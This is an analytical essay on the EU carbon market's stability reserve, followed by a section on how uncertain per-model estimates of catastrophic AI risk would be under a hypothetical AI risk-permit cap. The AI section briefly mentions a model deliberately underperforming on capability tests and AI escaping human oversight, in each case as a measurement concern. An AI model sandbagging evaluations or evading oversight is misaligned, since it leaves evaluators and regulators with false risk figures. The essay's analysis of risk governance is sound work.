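Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, which are those that companies and traders hold beyond what they need to cover emissions so far. This count determines how many allowances governments auction over the 12 months from the following September.

| Allowances in circulation on 31 December | Change to auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | The reserve takes in 24% of the number in circulation |
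| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes in everything above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Less than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

When the surplus is in the range where the reserve neither withholds nor releases allowances, power companies have enough to cover the electricity they sell in advance. The upper threshold is 833 million because lawmakers originally set the intake at 12% of the surplus and wanted to withhold at least 100 million allowances at a time, and 12% of 833 million is 100 million. In 2018 they doubled the rate to 24%, so a surplus just over 833 million then triggered an intake of 200 million, while one just under it triggered none.

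The 2023 revision removed this jump by adding the band from 833 to 1,096 million. At 1,096 million, both formulas give about 263 million, whether calculated as 24% of 1,096 million or as 1,096 million minus 833 million.

The 2018 reform also introduced invalidation, which since 2023 has permanently cancelled allowances in the reserve above a threshold. The threshold was at first the number of allowances auctioned in the previous year, and since 2024 it has been 400 million. The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026) says lawmakers chose this level to make the size of the reserve predictable. Without invalidation, the reserve would only postpone auctions, as the EU had done in 2014, though with no set end date.

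### The calculation for 2025

The Commission adds up all the allowances and credits that have entered the market and subtracts companies' total emissions. The count starts in 2008 for most of the system, with the first five years included as a single figure, the surplus at the end of 2012. Shipping and aviation are counted only from 2024.

| Up to 31 December 2025 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Banked from 2008 to 2012 | 1,749.5 |
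| Free allowances since 2013 | 9,229.7 |
| Auctioned allowances since 2013 | 8,779.4 |
| Allowances that governments used toward other climate targets | 37.0 |
| Allowances sold to fund the NER300 technology program | 300.0 |
| International credits used for 2013 to 2020 | 497.2 |
| **Total supply** | **20,592.9** |
| Verified emissions since 2013 | 19,568.6 |
| Allowances that holders cancelled voluntarily | 0.7 |
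| **In circulation** | **1,023.5** |

The 1,023,494,202 allowances in circulation fall between the thresholds of 833 million and 1,096 million, so the reserve takes in the excess over 833 million, which is 190,494,202 allowances. Governments will auction that many fewer between September 2026 and August 2027. The previous year's intake was 275.5 million, or 24% of the 1,148 million then in circulation. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that circulation had never before dropped below the 1,096 million threshold.

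According to the Commission, the reserve held 400 million allowances on 1 January 2025 and took in 269.7 million during the year. On 1 January 2026 it again held exactly 400 million, which implies that the EU had invalidated, or cancelled, the 269.7 million.

Every number in this calculation comes from a registry, an auction or a verified report. Unlike the national plans of 2004, the calculation contains no forecasts or estimates of business-as-usual emissions.

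### Can the reserve repair a wrong cap?

This test applies the reserve's real thresholds to an invented market. Suppose the cap provides 1,000 million allowances a year, but plants would emit only 900 million tonnes a year even without the scheme. If 833 million allowances are in circulation at the start, circulation rises to 933 million after a year. The reserve then takes in 100 million over the following year, which offsets that year's new surplus and keeps circulation at 933 million. From the second year on, companies receive only 900 million new allowances a year, even though nobody has worked out that the cap was 100 million too high.

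This only partly corrects the surplus, because new supply has fallen only to the business-as-usual level and companies still have no need to cut emissions. They also hold enough spare allowances to cover more than a year of emissions. Allowances have a price in this market only if traders expect the cap to fall, and the EU's cap falls every year. The reserve removes some of the old allowances that would otherwise delay the effect of the falling cap.

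Larger errors leave a larger surplus. From 2008 to 2012, unused allowances built up by an average of 350 million a year. If that continued indefinitely and the reserve removed 24% of the allowances in circulation each year, the number in circulation would level off at about 1.46 billion, where removals would equal the 350 million being added. At the original removal rate of 12%, it would level off at about 2.9 billion.

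The reserve would have made the first-phase surplus worse. Companies had about 80 million spare allowances at the end of 2005 and 168 million at the end of 2007. Both figures are far below the 400 million threshold, so today's rules would have called for releasing another 100 million allowances a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the EU chose the thresholds for a market in which companies save allowances for years ahead. But it shows that the reserve limits how many spare allowances build up over many years and does not detect whether a particular year's cap is binding.

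When a cap is too tight, the reserve can release only the allowances it has taken in. A stock of 400 million lasts four years if the reserve releases 100 million a year. If companies are short by 150 million a year, those releases cover two thirds of the gap until the stock runs out.

### Surplus and price since the reserve

The number of allowances in circulation fell from about 2.1 billion at the end of 2013 to 1.02 billion at the end of 2025. The reserve removed many more allowances than that difference. By the end of 2024 the EU had invalidated 3.2 billion, according to the European Commission's *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026). Adding back those, the later cancellations and the 400 million still in the reserve would put circulation at around 5 billion. Without the reserve, the total would have been lower than that, because so many allowances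 would have reduced the price and raised emissions, which would have used some of them up.

The reserve's effect on the price is harder to establish. Allowances rose from about €8 to €25 during 2018, after lawmakers had approved the higher intake rate and invalidation but before the reserve had taken in any allowances, as we would expect if traders anticipated the cuts in supply. The price was about €80 by the end of 2021 and €79.11 on 17 July 2026, according to S&P Global. But the EU also adopted a stricter 2030 target in this period and planned a faster decline of the cap. Gas also became very expensive in 2021 and 2022, which made power companies burn more coal. Comparing prices before and after cannot separate these causes.

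The pandemic is a somewhat better comparison. Emissions fell by more than a tenth in 2020, much as they had in 2009. The price dropped from about €24 to €15 in March 2020 but was back above €25 by July, whereas after 2009 it stayed low for years. The number of allowances in circulation rose from 1.39 to 1.58 billion, and the reserve took in 24% of the higher number. The economy also recovered faster than after 2009, so the reserve explains only part of the price recovery.

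### A trigger based on quantity

The reserve responds to the number of allowances in circulation, not their price. A large surplus usually goes with a low price, but companies may also save allowances because they expect the cap to become much tighter, and that expectation raises the price. At the end of 2021, 1.45 billion allowances were in circulation at a price of about €80. The reserve took in almost 350 million over the following year, during an energy crisis. The law does provide for a release after a sharp and lasting price rise, but it has no matching rule for low prices.

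A minimum auction price, like the one RGGI uses, would act on the price directly and immediately. Defenders of the reserve answer that the EU would first have to agree on the right price. Opponents of a minimum price could also argue that it is a tax, which every member state would have to approve. The surplus can be counted, and lawmakers from countries with different views on the carbon price could agree that 2 billion spare allowances were too many. This is a good political argument for a trigger based on the surplus, though it doesn't make the trigger more accurate.

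The reserve is also slow. If a factory closes in January 2025, its lower emissions enter the count at the end of that year. The Commission publishes the result around the start of June 2026, and auctions shrink between September 2026 and August 2027, 20 to 31 months after the closure. Banking makes the delay less harmful, but only if traders expect the rules to last. They can then use the published rules to work out how many allowances the reserve will take in, and adjust the price before it happens.

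### How the reserve changes total emissions

Under a fixed cap with banking, extra cuts in one place don't reduce total emissions. If Germany closes a coal plant early, the plant's unused allowances let someone else emit the same amount. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one side makes the other rise. Grischa Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, pointed out that invalidation changes this. An unused allowance adds to the number in circulation, so the reserve takes in more and the EU eventually cancels more.

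Under the 24% rule, the reserve removes 24% of an extra unused allowance in the first year and 24% of the remainder in each later year. After five years it has removed 1 − 0.76^5, or about 75%. The effect is stronger when circulation is between 833 and 1,096 million allowances, as it is now. If companies had emitted one million tonnes less in 2025, the reserve would have taken in exactly one million more allowances. Perino calls the puncture temporary because it closes once circulation falls below 833 million. After that, unused allowances stay in the market and other companies can use them.

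The same mechanism can also raise emissions, as Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl (2021) show in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*. Suppose governments announce that they will close coal plants in 2040, which will reduce demand for allowances by 100 million. Traders expect allowances to be cheaper in the 2040s, so they save fewer and today's price falls. Companies then emit, say, 40 million tonnes more over the next few years, which leaves 40 million fewer allowances in circulation. With circulation in the current band, the reserve takes in 40 million fewer allowances and the EU cancels 40 million fewer.

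By 2040 the reserve may have stopped taking in allowances. If so, other companies can use the 100 million that the coal plants don't need. Companies will then use 40 million more allowances in total, so a policy meant to reduce emissions will have increased them by 40 million tonnes.

The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how far ahead companies plan. Many plan only a few years ahead, and the EU has changed the reserve so often that few traders can be confident about its rules in 2040. Closing the plants sooner would also reverse the effect, because it would add to the allowances in circulation while the reserve is still taking them in. A government that closes a power station can also cancel the matching allowances itself. Germany has done this, but the Commission's figures show only 514,000 allowances cancelled, too few to have mattered much so far.

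### The dispute over invalidation in 2026

On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop invalidating allowances and keep them all in the reserve. The cap will be much smaller after the mid-2030s, and the Commission argued that a larger stock would help if allowances became too scarce. The proposal also responded to complaints from EU leaders about high and volatile energy prices.

*Shooting blanks* (2026), a briefing by the environmental group Carbon Market Watch, argues that more firepower "misses the target". According to Carbon Pulse's *Axing MSR ‘invalidation clause’ risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market* (2026), the group urged lawmakers to reject the plan because it would "neutralise" the reserve's main function and risk another long period of oversupply and low prices.

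Ending invalidation would not immediately put any allowances on the market, because they would stay in the reserve until circulation fell below 400 million. But traders would know that the allowances still existed and that future lawmakers could decide to sell them. In 2022 the Commission proposed selling allowances from the reserve to help pay for RePowerEU, its plan to stop relying on Russian fuel. Lawmakers chose to sell other allowances instead, which still added to the surplus. A Commerzbank analyst quoted in FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises 3% on RePowerEU supply* (2025) gives those sales as the main reason circulation rose by 3% in 2024.

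Parliament and the member states reached a compromise on 20 October that keeps invalidation but raises the threshold from 400 to 700 million allowances (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). They also agreed to consider lowering the threshold gradually as part of the wider carbon market reform.

In November, Parliament approved the deal by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The Council, which represents the member states, had promised in a letter of 28 October to endorse Parliament's text, so only its formal adoption remained before publication. The decision takes effect three days after publication, and the old threshold applies until then.

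The date matters because the EU has been cancelling allowances each January. The reserve started 2026 with 400 million allowances. The intake rules add about 184 million from January to August and 63 million from September to December, bringing the total to roughly 647 million by the end of the year. The EU will cancel about 247 million of them if the old threshold still applies on 1 January 2027, and none if the new one applies.

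The reserve would pass 700 million allowances during 2027, and under the new threshold, cancellations would resume in January 2028. The compromise preserves 300 million allowances that the EU would otherwise have cancelled, enough for three more years of releases at the current rate. Ending cancellations would have preserved every allowance the reserve took in from then on.

### The reserve after 2030

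ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) describes wider changes that the Commission proposed in July 2026. From 2028 the intake rate would return to 12%, and releases would become gradual. If 370 million allowances were in circulation, the reserve would release 30 million instead of a fixed 100 million, bringing the total to 400 million. It would release the full 100 million only if fewer than 300 million were in circulation.

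From 2029, all the thresholds and the maximum release would shrink by 4% a year because the market is shrinking. The table shows approximate values, assuming each cut is 4% of the previous year's figure.

| Millions of allowances | Now | 2028 | 2031 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full intake rate applies above | 1,096 | 947 | 838 | 580 |
| Intake begins above | 833 | 833 | 737 | 510 |
| Release begins below | 400 | 400 | 354 | 245 |
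| Full release applies below | 400 | 300 | 265 | 184 |
| Full release | 100 | 100 | 88 | 61 |
| *Full intake rate* | *24%* | *12%* | *12%* | *12%* |

The threshold of 947 million is calculated the same way as the current 1,096 million. It is the level at which 12% of the allowances in circulation equals the excess over 833 million, with both at about 114 million. The Commission would also correct the count of allowances in circulation by subtracting airlines' net demand from 2012 to 2023, which would lower the count by about 173 million and make releases more likely.

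*Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Germany's Öko-Institut, concludes that the reform as a whole would create a new surplus. It starts from the 3.5 billion allowances that current rules would provide from 2031 to 2040. The slower decline of the cap would add 1.6 billion, and smaller changes, including allowances to pay for carbon removal and industrial investment, would add another 650 million. Companies would carry over 600 million from earlier years, and about 1 billion would be in the reserve or set aside from it for new plants. The total is about 7.3 billion, or 35% more than the 5.4 billion tonnes that plants could emit on a path consistent with the EU's 2040 target.

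That total overstates what companies could use, because many of the allowances in the reserve would never return to the market. Graichen and colleagues therefore also simulate the reserve year by year. In their simulation, more than 600 million allowances stay in circulation until 2040, when they equal about 120% of that year's cap. The reserve keeps the surplus from growing much, but its thresholds fall too slowly to shrink the surplus in line with the cap. In 2019 the cap was more than twice the level at which intake begins, and by 2040 it would be about 40% below that level.

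Critics such as the European Environmental Bureau worry about the lower intake rate, and the bureau's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* warns of "chronic oversupply". In the simulation, the lower rate makes little difference because the number of allowances in circulation mostly stays in the band where the reserve takes in the entire excess at either rate. The lower rate would matter if emissions fell faster than projected, as they did after 2008, because a large surplus would then take much longer to clear.

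The analysis dates from July and assumes that invalidation ends completely in 2027. The October compromise reduces the problem somewhat. On the Öko-Institut's figures, the reserve would hold about 800 million allowances when the new period begins, so a threshold of 700 million would remove about 100 million, and more later if the reserve kept taking allowances in.

EU leaders want to agree on the July package by the end of March 2027. The package survived a key vote in early December, but part of the center-right was still resisting it, according to Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026). Lawmakers disagreed about how quickly industry should have to pay for its emissions and whether foreign carbon credits should again count toward the EU's climate goals.

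## How uncertain estimates of catastrophic AI risk are

The EU corrected its carbon cap with records of what plants had emitted. A regulator issuing risk permits would have no such records, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. It would have to rely on estimates of AI risk, which measure three different things.

Total risk is the chance that any AI, from any developer, causes a catastrophe over a period of years or decades. Added risk is the increase in that chance due to one model. Residual risk is the added risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. In an invented example, total risk might be 5% over ten years. One model might add 0.04 percentage points in a year if anyone could use it without safeguards, and 0.004 percentage points with filters that stop nine in ten attackers from getting its help.

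A permit scheme needs estimates of each model's added or residual risk, because each developer has to hold permits for its own model. Most published probabilities are for total risk. Dividing that total equally among models would not help, since a few of the most capable models probably account for most of it.

### What experts believe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in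 financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

The highest figure was for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that can, for example, develop weapons, deceive people or spread copies of themselves. On average, experts gave these a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or 12% if companies and governments made pragmatic efforts to prevent it. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure, 16.9 to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't measure how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

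Spread evenly over five years, 21.5% is about 4.7% a year, almost 50 times the one-in-a-thousand cap in the earlier permit example. Part of the difference may come from the definition, which combines deaths with financial and other harm. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. A regulator who wanted to cap only mass deaths could not use the 21.5%.

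The regulator could not add up the 24 risks either. Experts gave each at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts, so the sum would be at least 120%. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. One catastrophe may also make another more likely. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur.

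They describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be most worried, and people who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part.

Experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 participants from both groups made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

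By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given a 25% chance to the score that language models reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while superforecasters had given it 7.2%. This counts somewhat in the experts' favor, but forecasting test scores is different from forecasting extinction, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

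Individual experts disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it practically zero. The paper's survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the subject may raise people's estimates, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

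Language models' estimates vary much less than AI researchers' estimates do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in an earlier survey. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8% for the models and from 0 to 70% for the researchers.

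| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Tournament experts | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI researchers (Kauk) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
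| Language models (Kauk) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 10% (median) |

The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts. More expensive models gave higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, so a regulator's figure would depend on which model it used. A regulator that used the human survey instead would still have to choose between the median and a mean more than three times as high.

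In a published scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. This comes close to a catastrophe-probability cap without trading. The group judges that it would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adopts the scenario but uses these numbers only as illustrations, and it repeats its calculations with a reduction from 25% to 10%. All these figures are for total risk, so an assessor could not use them to determine the risk from a single model.

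### Building an estimate for one model

An assessor could instead build an estimate from smaller parts, as engineers do for nuclear power stations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this for AI. The research organization SaferAI developed the method mainly for cyberattacks.

The assessor first chooses a scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The assessor then divides the scenario into parts that an expert can estimate: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Past incidents and expert review provide a baseline estimate of each part in the absence of AI.

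To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, the assessor picks a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI models. Experts then estimate how each part of the scenario would change if attackers had a model that could solve the tasks up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between these. They can revise their answers after discussing them. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the whole scenario.

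If an attack has to complete every step, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If a step can be completed in two independent ways, with chances a and b, the chance that at least one works is a + b − ab. For example, two methods with chances of 30% and 20% give a combined chance of 44%.

Suppose, in an invented example, that one group a year attempts a mass-casualty attack that takes four steps, with a 10% chance of success at each. The chance of a catastrophe that year is 0.1⁴, or 100 in a million. A new AI model raises the chance of success at each step to 15%, and the chance of a catastrophe to 0.15⁴, or about 506 in a million. The model's added risk is about 406 in a million, the 0.04% in the example at the start. If each permit covers one in a million, the developer needs 406 permits, or about 41 if filters stop nine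 in ten attackers from getting the model's help.

But if the true chance with the model is 20% at each step, five percentage points higher than estimated, the added risk is 1,500 in a million, almost four times the estimate.

### Where the errors come from

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tested the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. They found the baseline data poor, even though cybercrime should be one of the easier cases because attacks happen every day. Criminals publish little about their failures, victims often keep attacks quiet, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. European governments had a similar problem in 2004, but they could at least ask factories for their fuel records.

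Expert review can catch some errors. The team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one expert, in a field with many past cases.

Finding enough experts was harder. The team invited 43, and nine accepted. These experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

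For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, which human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies these numbers, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

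Several of the method's simplifications probably make its estimates too low. The team mostly chose kinds of attack that already happen, and it assigned zero probability to routes to success it had not modeled. Experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, but the method doesn't link that number to the chance of success, though more people would probably try an attack that is more likely to work. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so they give too little weight to rare, enormous losses.

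A more serious error can affect every scenario at once. Testers may fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the model may deliberately perform badly. Either would make the benchmark score and every estimate based on it too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other number in the calculation if they included it.

The method also doesn't produce the figure a permit regulator needs. Each scenario requires so much detail that the team gave up calculating a total across all of them. Loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, has no baseline without AI to start from.

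### Catastrophes nobody has listed

Even perfect estimates for every scenario on a list would leave out the risk from scenarios not on it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. It argues that analysts tend to treat the worst past event as the worst possible one, a mistake known as the Lucretius problem.

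Their remedy is to have one group write a detailed story of how a catastrophe could unfold, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The groups then repeat the process with new stories. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has ever happened.

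Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by not speculating:

missed loss per year = chance of overlooking the scenario × yearly frequency × average loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe happens on average once in 500 years and costs $1 trillion. Its expected cost is $2 billion a year. An analyst who has a 75% chance of overlooking it will leave out an average of $1.5 billion a year.

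The formula assumes that underwriters' errors average out to zero, so its result that speculation helps holds only if they can judge events that have never happened. It also leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a team may become overconfident after studying many scenarios and underestimate what is still missing. But they think detailed stories can reduce exaggerated fears by showing underwriters how many things would have to go wrong.

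### What developers publish

AI developers know more about their models than any outside assessor, but they rarely publish probabilities of catastrophe. Their safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as its score on a test of hacking ability, and list the safeguards required above each one. Murray and colleagues point out that these thresholds are defined by capability rather than risk.

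Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes judgments of risk in words rather than numbers. In its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, it concluded that the overall risk was "very low", though higher than for previous models. That description would fit a rise from one in a million to two in a million, and perhaps also a rise to one in ten thousand. In the permit example, a model with a risk of two in a million would need 2 permits, and a model with a risk of one in ten thousand would need 100.

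Verbal risk ratings can also change without anyone knowing by how much. Anthropic (2026) first described the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card, the report that accompanies a new model. On 25 June it corrected this to "very low", the wording already used in the body of the report.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). It was also less confident than before in its "low" rating for AI that automates research, partly because its best tests had become too easy to tell strong models apart (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report). The SaferAI method would have the same problem, because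 it needs benchmarks that models cannot yet fully solve.

The August report also shows that residual risk can differ from what a developer believes it to be. Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It had not noticed this earlier, and it revised its judgment of chemical and biological risk. In the permit example, turning the filters off for everyone would raise the requirement from 41 permits to 406. The real effect was probably much smaller, since contractors are presumably less likely than the public to attempt an attack.

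METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that called the risk from automated research very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low, but the report does not give a regulator a reliable figure for it.

Describing the risk in words may be more honest than giving a falsely precise number. Murray and colleagues describe a compromise, taken from work by Wisakanto and colleagues, that uses wide probability bands. If a band ran from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, a model in it would need between 10 and 100 permits, and the regulator would still have to pick a number.

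### What an experiment can settle

Experiments can replace some of the guesses with measurements. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

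Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also usually got further on tasks they did not finish. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

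The trial makes a very large average benefit for beginners unlikely, at least with those models, but it doesn't show that AI was no help. So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

It also provides a rare check on expert estimates. Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how many people would succeed and probably how much AI would help. In the forecasting tournament, by contrast, experts underestimated AI progress, so a regulator could not correct expert estimates by adjusting them all in the same direction.

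Even a careful trial leaves a wide range of risk estimates when an attack takes several steps. Suppose AI multiplies the chance of success at each step of the invented four-step attack by the same amount. At the trial's central estimate of 1.42, the model adds about 307 in a million to the risk. At the top of the trial's range, 2.62, it adds about 4,600 in a million, and at the bottom of the range, AI makes the attack less likely. The developer would therefore need anywhere from zero to about 4,600 permits.

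This calculation extends the results well beyond what the trial tested. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", since newer models or more skilled users could do better. The trial also could not measure how many people would attempt an attack, and doubling that number would double the number of permits. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, by which time a developer could be applying for permits for a newer model.

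## How wrong risk estimates could leave a catastrophe cap without effect

Estimates of a single model's risk can differ by a factor of ten or more, so a cap on the sum of those estimates could fail without anyone noticing. The argument has five premises:

1. A regulator sets the cap by estimating how much risk AI models would pose without it.
2. The developers who supply or influence the estimates gain when the cap is generous.
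3. If the cap is higher than the total for which developers need permits, permits cost nothing and the scheme gives nobody a reason to reduce risk.
4. The EU discovered that its carbon cap was too high because verifiers checked what plants had emitted.
5. Nobody can check a catastrophe probability afterwards in the same way.

If all five premises are true, a cap on AI risk could be as loose as the EU's first carbon cap and stay that way, because no later measurement would reveal the mistake. Some of the premises are weaker than others.

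### Ten models and one cap

In a hypothetical example, a regulator estimates that each of ten AI models has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year, for a total of 2%. The regulator sets the cap 10% lower, at 1.8%, and issues 18,000 permits that each cover a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Evaluators then test the models and estimate the risk from each at only 0.05%. Each developer needs 500 permits, so the ten need 5,000. The other 13,000 are left over, so the permit price is zero.

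If the evaluations are right, the models' total risk is 0.5%, and the only mistake was setting the cap too high. If the evaluations underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, each model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the total risk is about 5%, almost three times the cap. In both cases the price is zero and the regulator's records look the same.

A regulator that sets the cap too high issues too many permits. Underestimating risk causes a different problem, because each permit then covers more risk than its face value. If estimates are ten times too low, a permit for a one-in-a-million risk lets a developer add a risk of ten in a million. A carbon market would have this problem if faulty records let plants emit ten tonnes for every one-tonne allowance.

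Suppose the regulator reacts to the zero price by lowering the cap to 0.45%, which is 10% below the evaluated total. Permits become scarce, and developers pay for enough safety work to reduce their evaluated risk by 10%. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that this work also reduces the true risk by 10%.

| | Evaluations are right | Evaluations are ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
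| Evaluated total | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| True total | 0.5% | about 5% |
| Price with a cap of 1.8% | zero | zero |
| Price with a cap of 0.45% | above zero | above zero |
| True total once developers meet the lower cap | 0.45% | about 4.5% |

If the evaluations are ten times too low, the market seems to work even though the true risk is ten times the cap. This failure is harder to notice than the EU's because the price doesn't collapse.

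Unused permits can also do harm, because under the 1.8% cap developers could release another 26 such models, or drop safeguards on the existing ones, without paying anything. If the evaluations' risk estimates were ten times too low, using all the permits would bring the sum of the true probabilities to 18%.

All ten estimates could easily be wrong in the same direction, because evaluators would probably use similar tests and expert judgments for every model. The total can also be too low even when every individual estimate is right. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) points out that several models may together exceed a risk threshold that each stays below on its own, for instance because they interact. Simulating those interactions might help, but the tool for this is still hypothetical.

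### Starting from current risk

A regulator setting the cap may well start from the existing level of risk, as governments did with carbon. AI developers do something similar when they judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much more dangerous it is than a chosen baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models, and warn that shifting baselines can hide a steady rise in total risk. For example, if each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, risk can more than double in eight releases even though each release stays within the limit.

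A permit scheme for AI would have the same problem if the regulator reset the cap based on the risk from the latest models, much as the EU based its second carbon cap on 2005 emissions. Riskier models would then lead to a higher cap. A regulator would be likely to start from current risk, but wouldn't have to.

### Overstating risk first and understating it later

Before the regulator hands out permits, developers gain from high risk estimates, because these raise the cap and, if permits are free, the developers' own shares. Afterwards they gain from low estimates, because a model with a lower estimate needs fewer permits.

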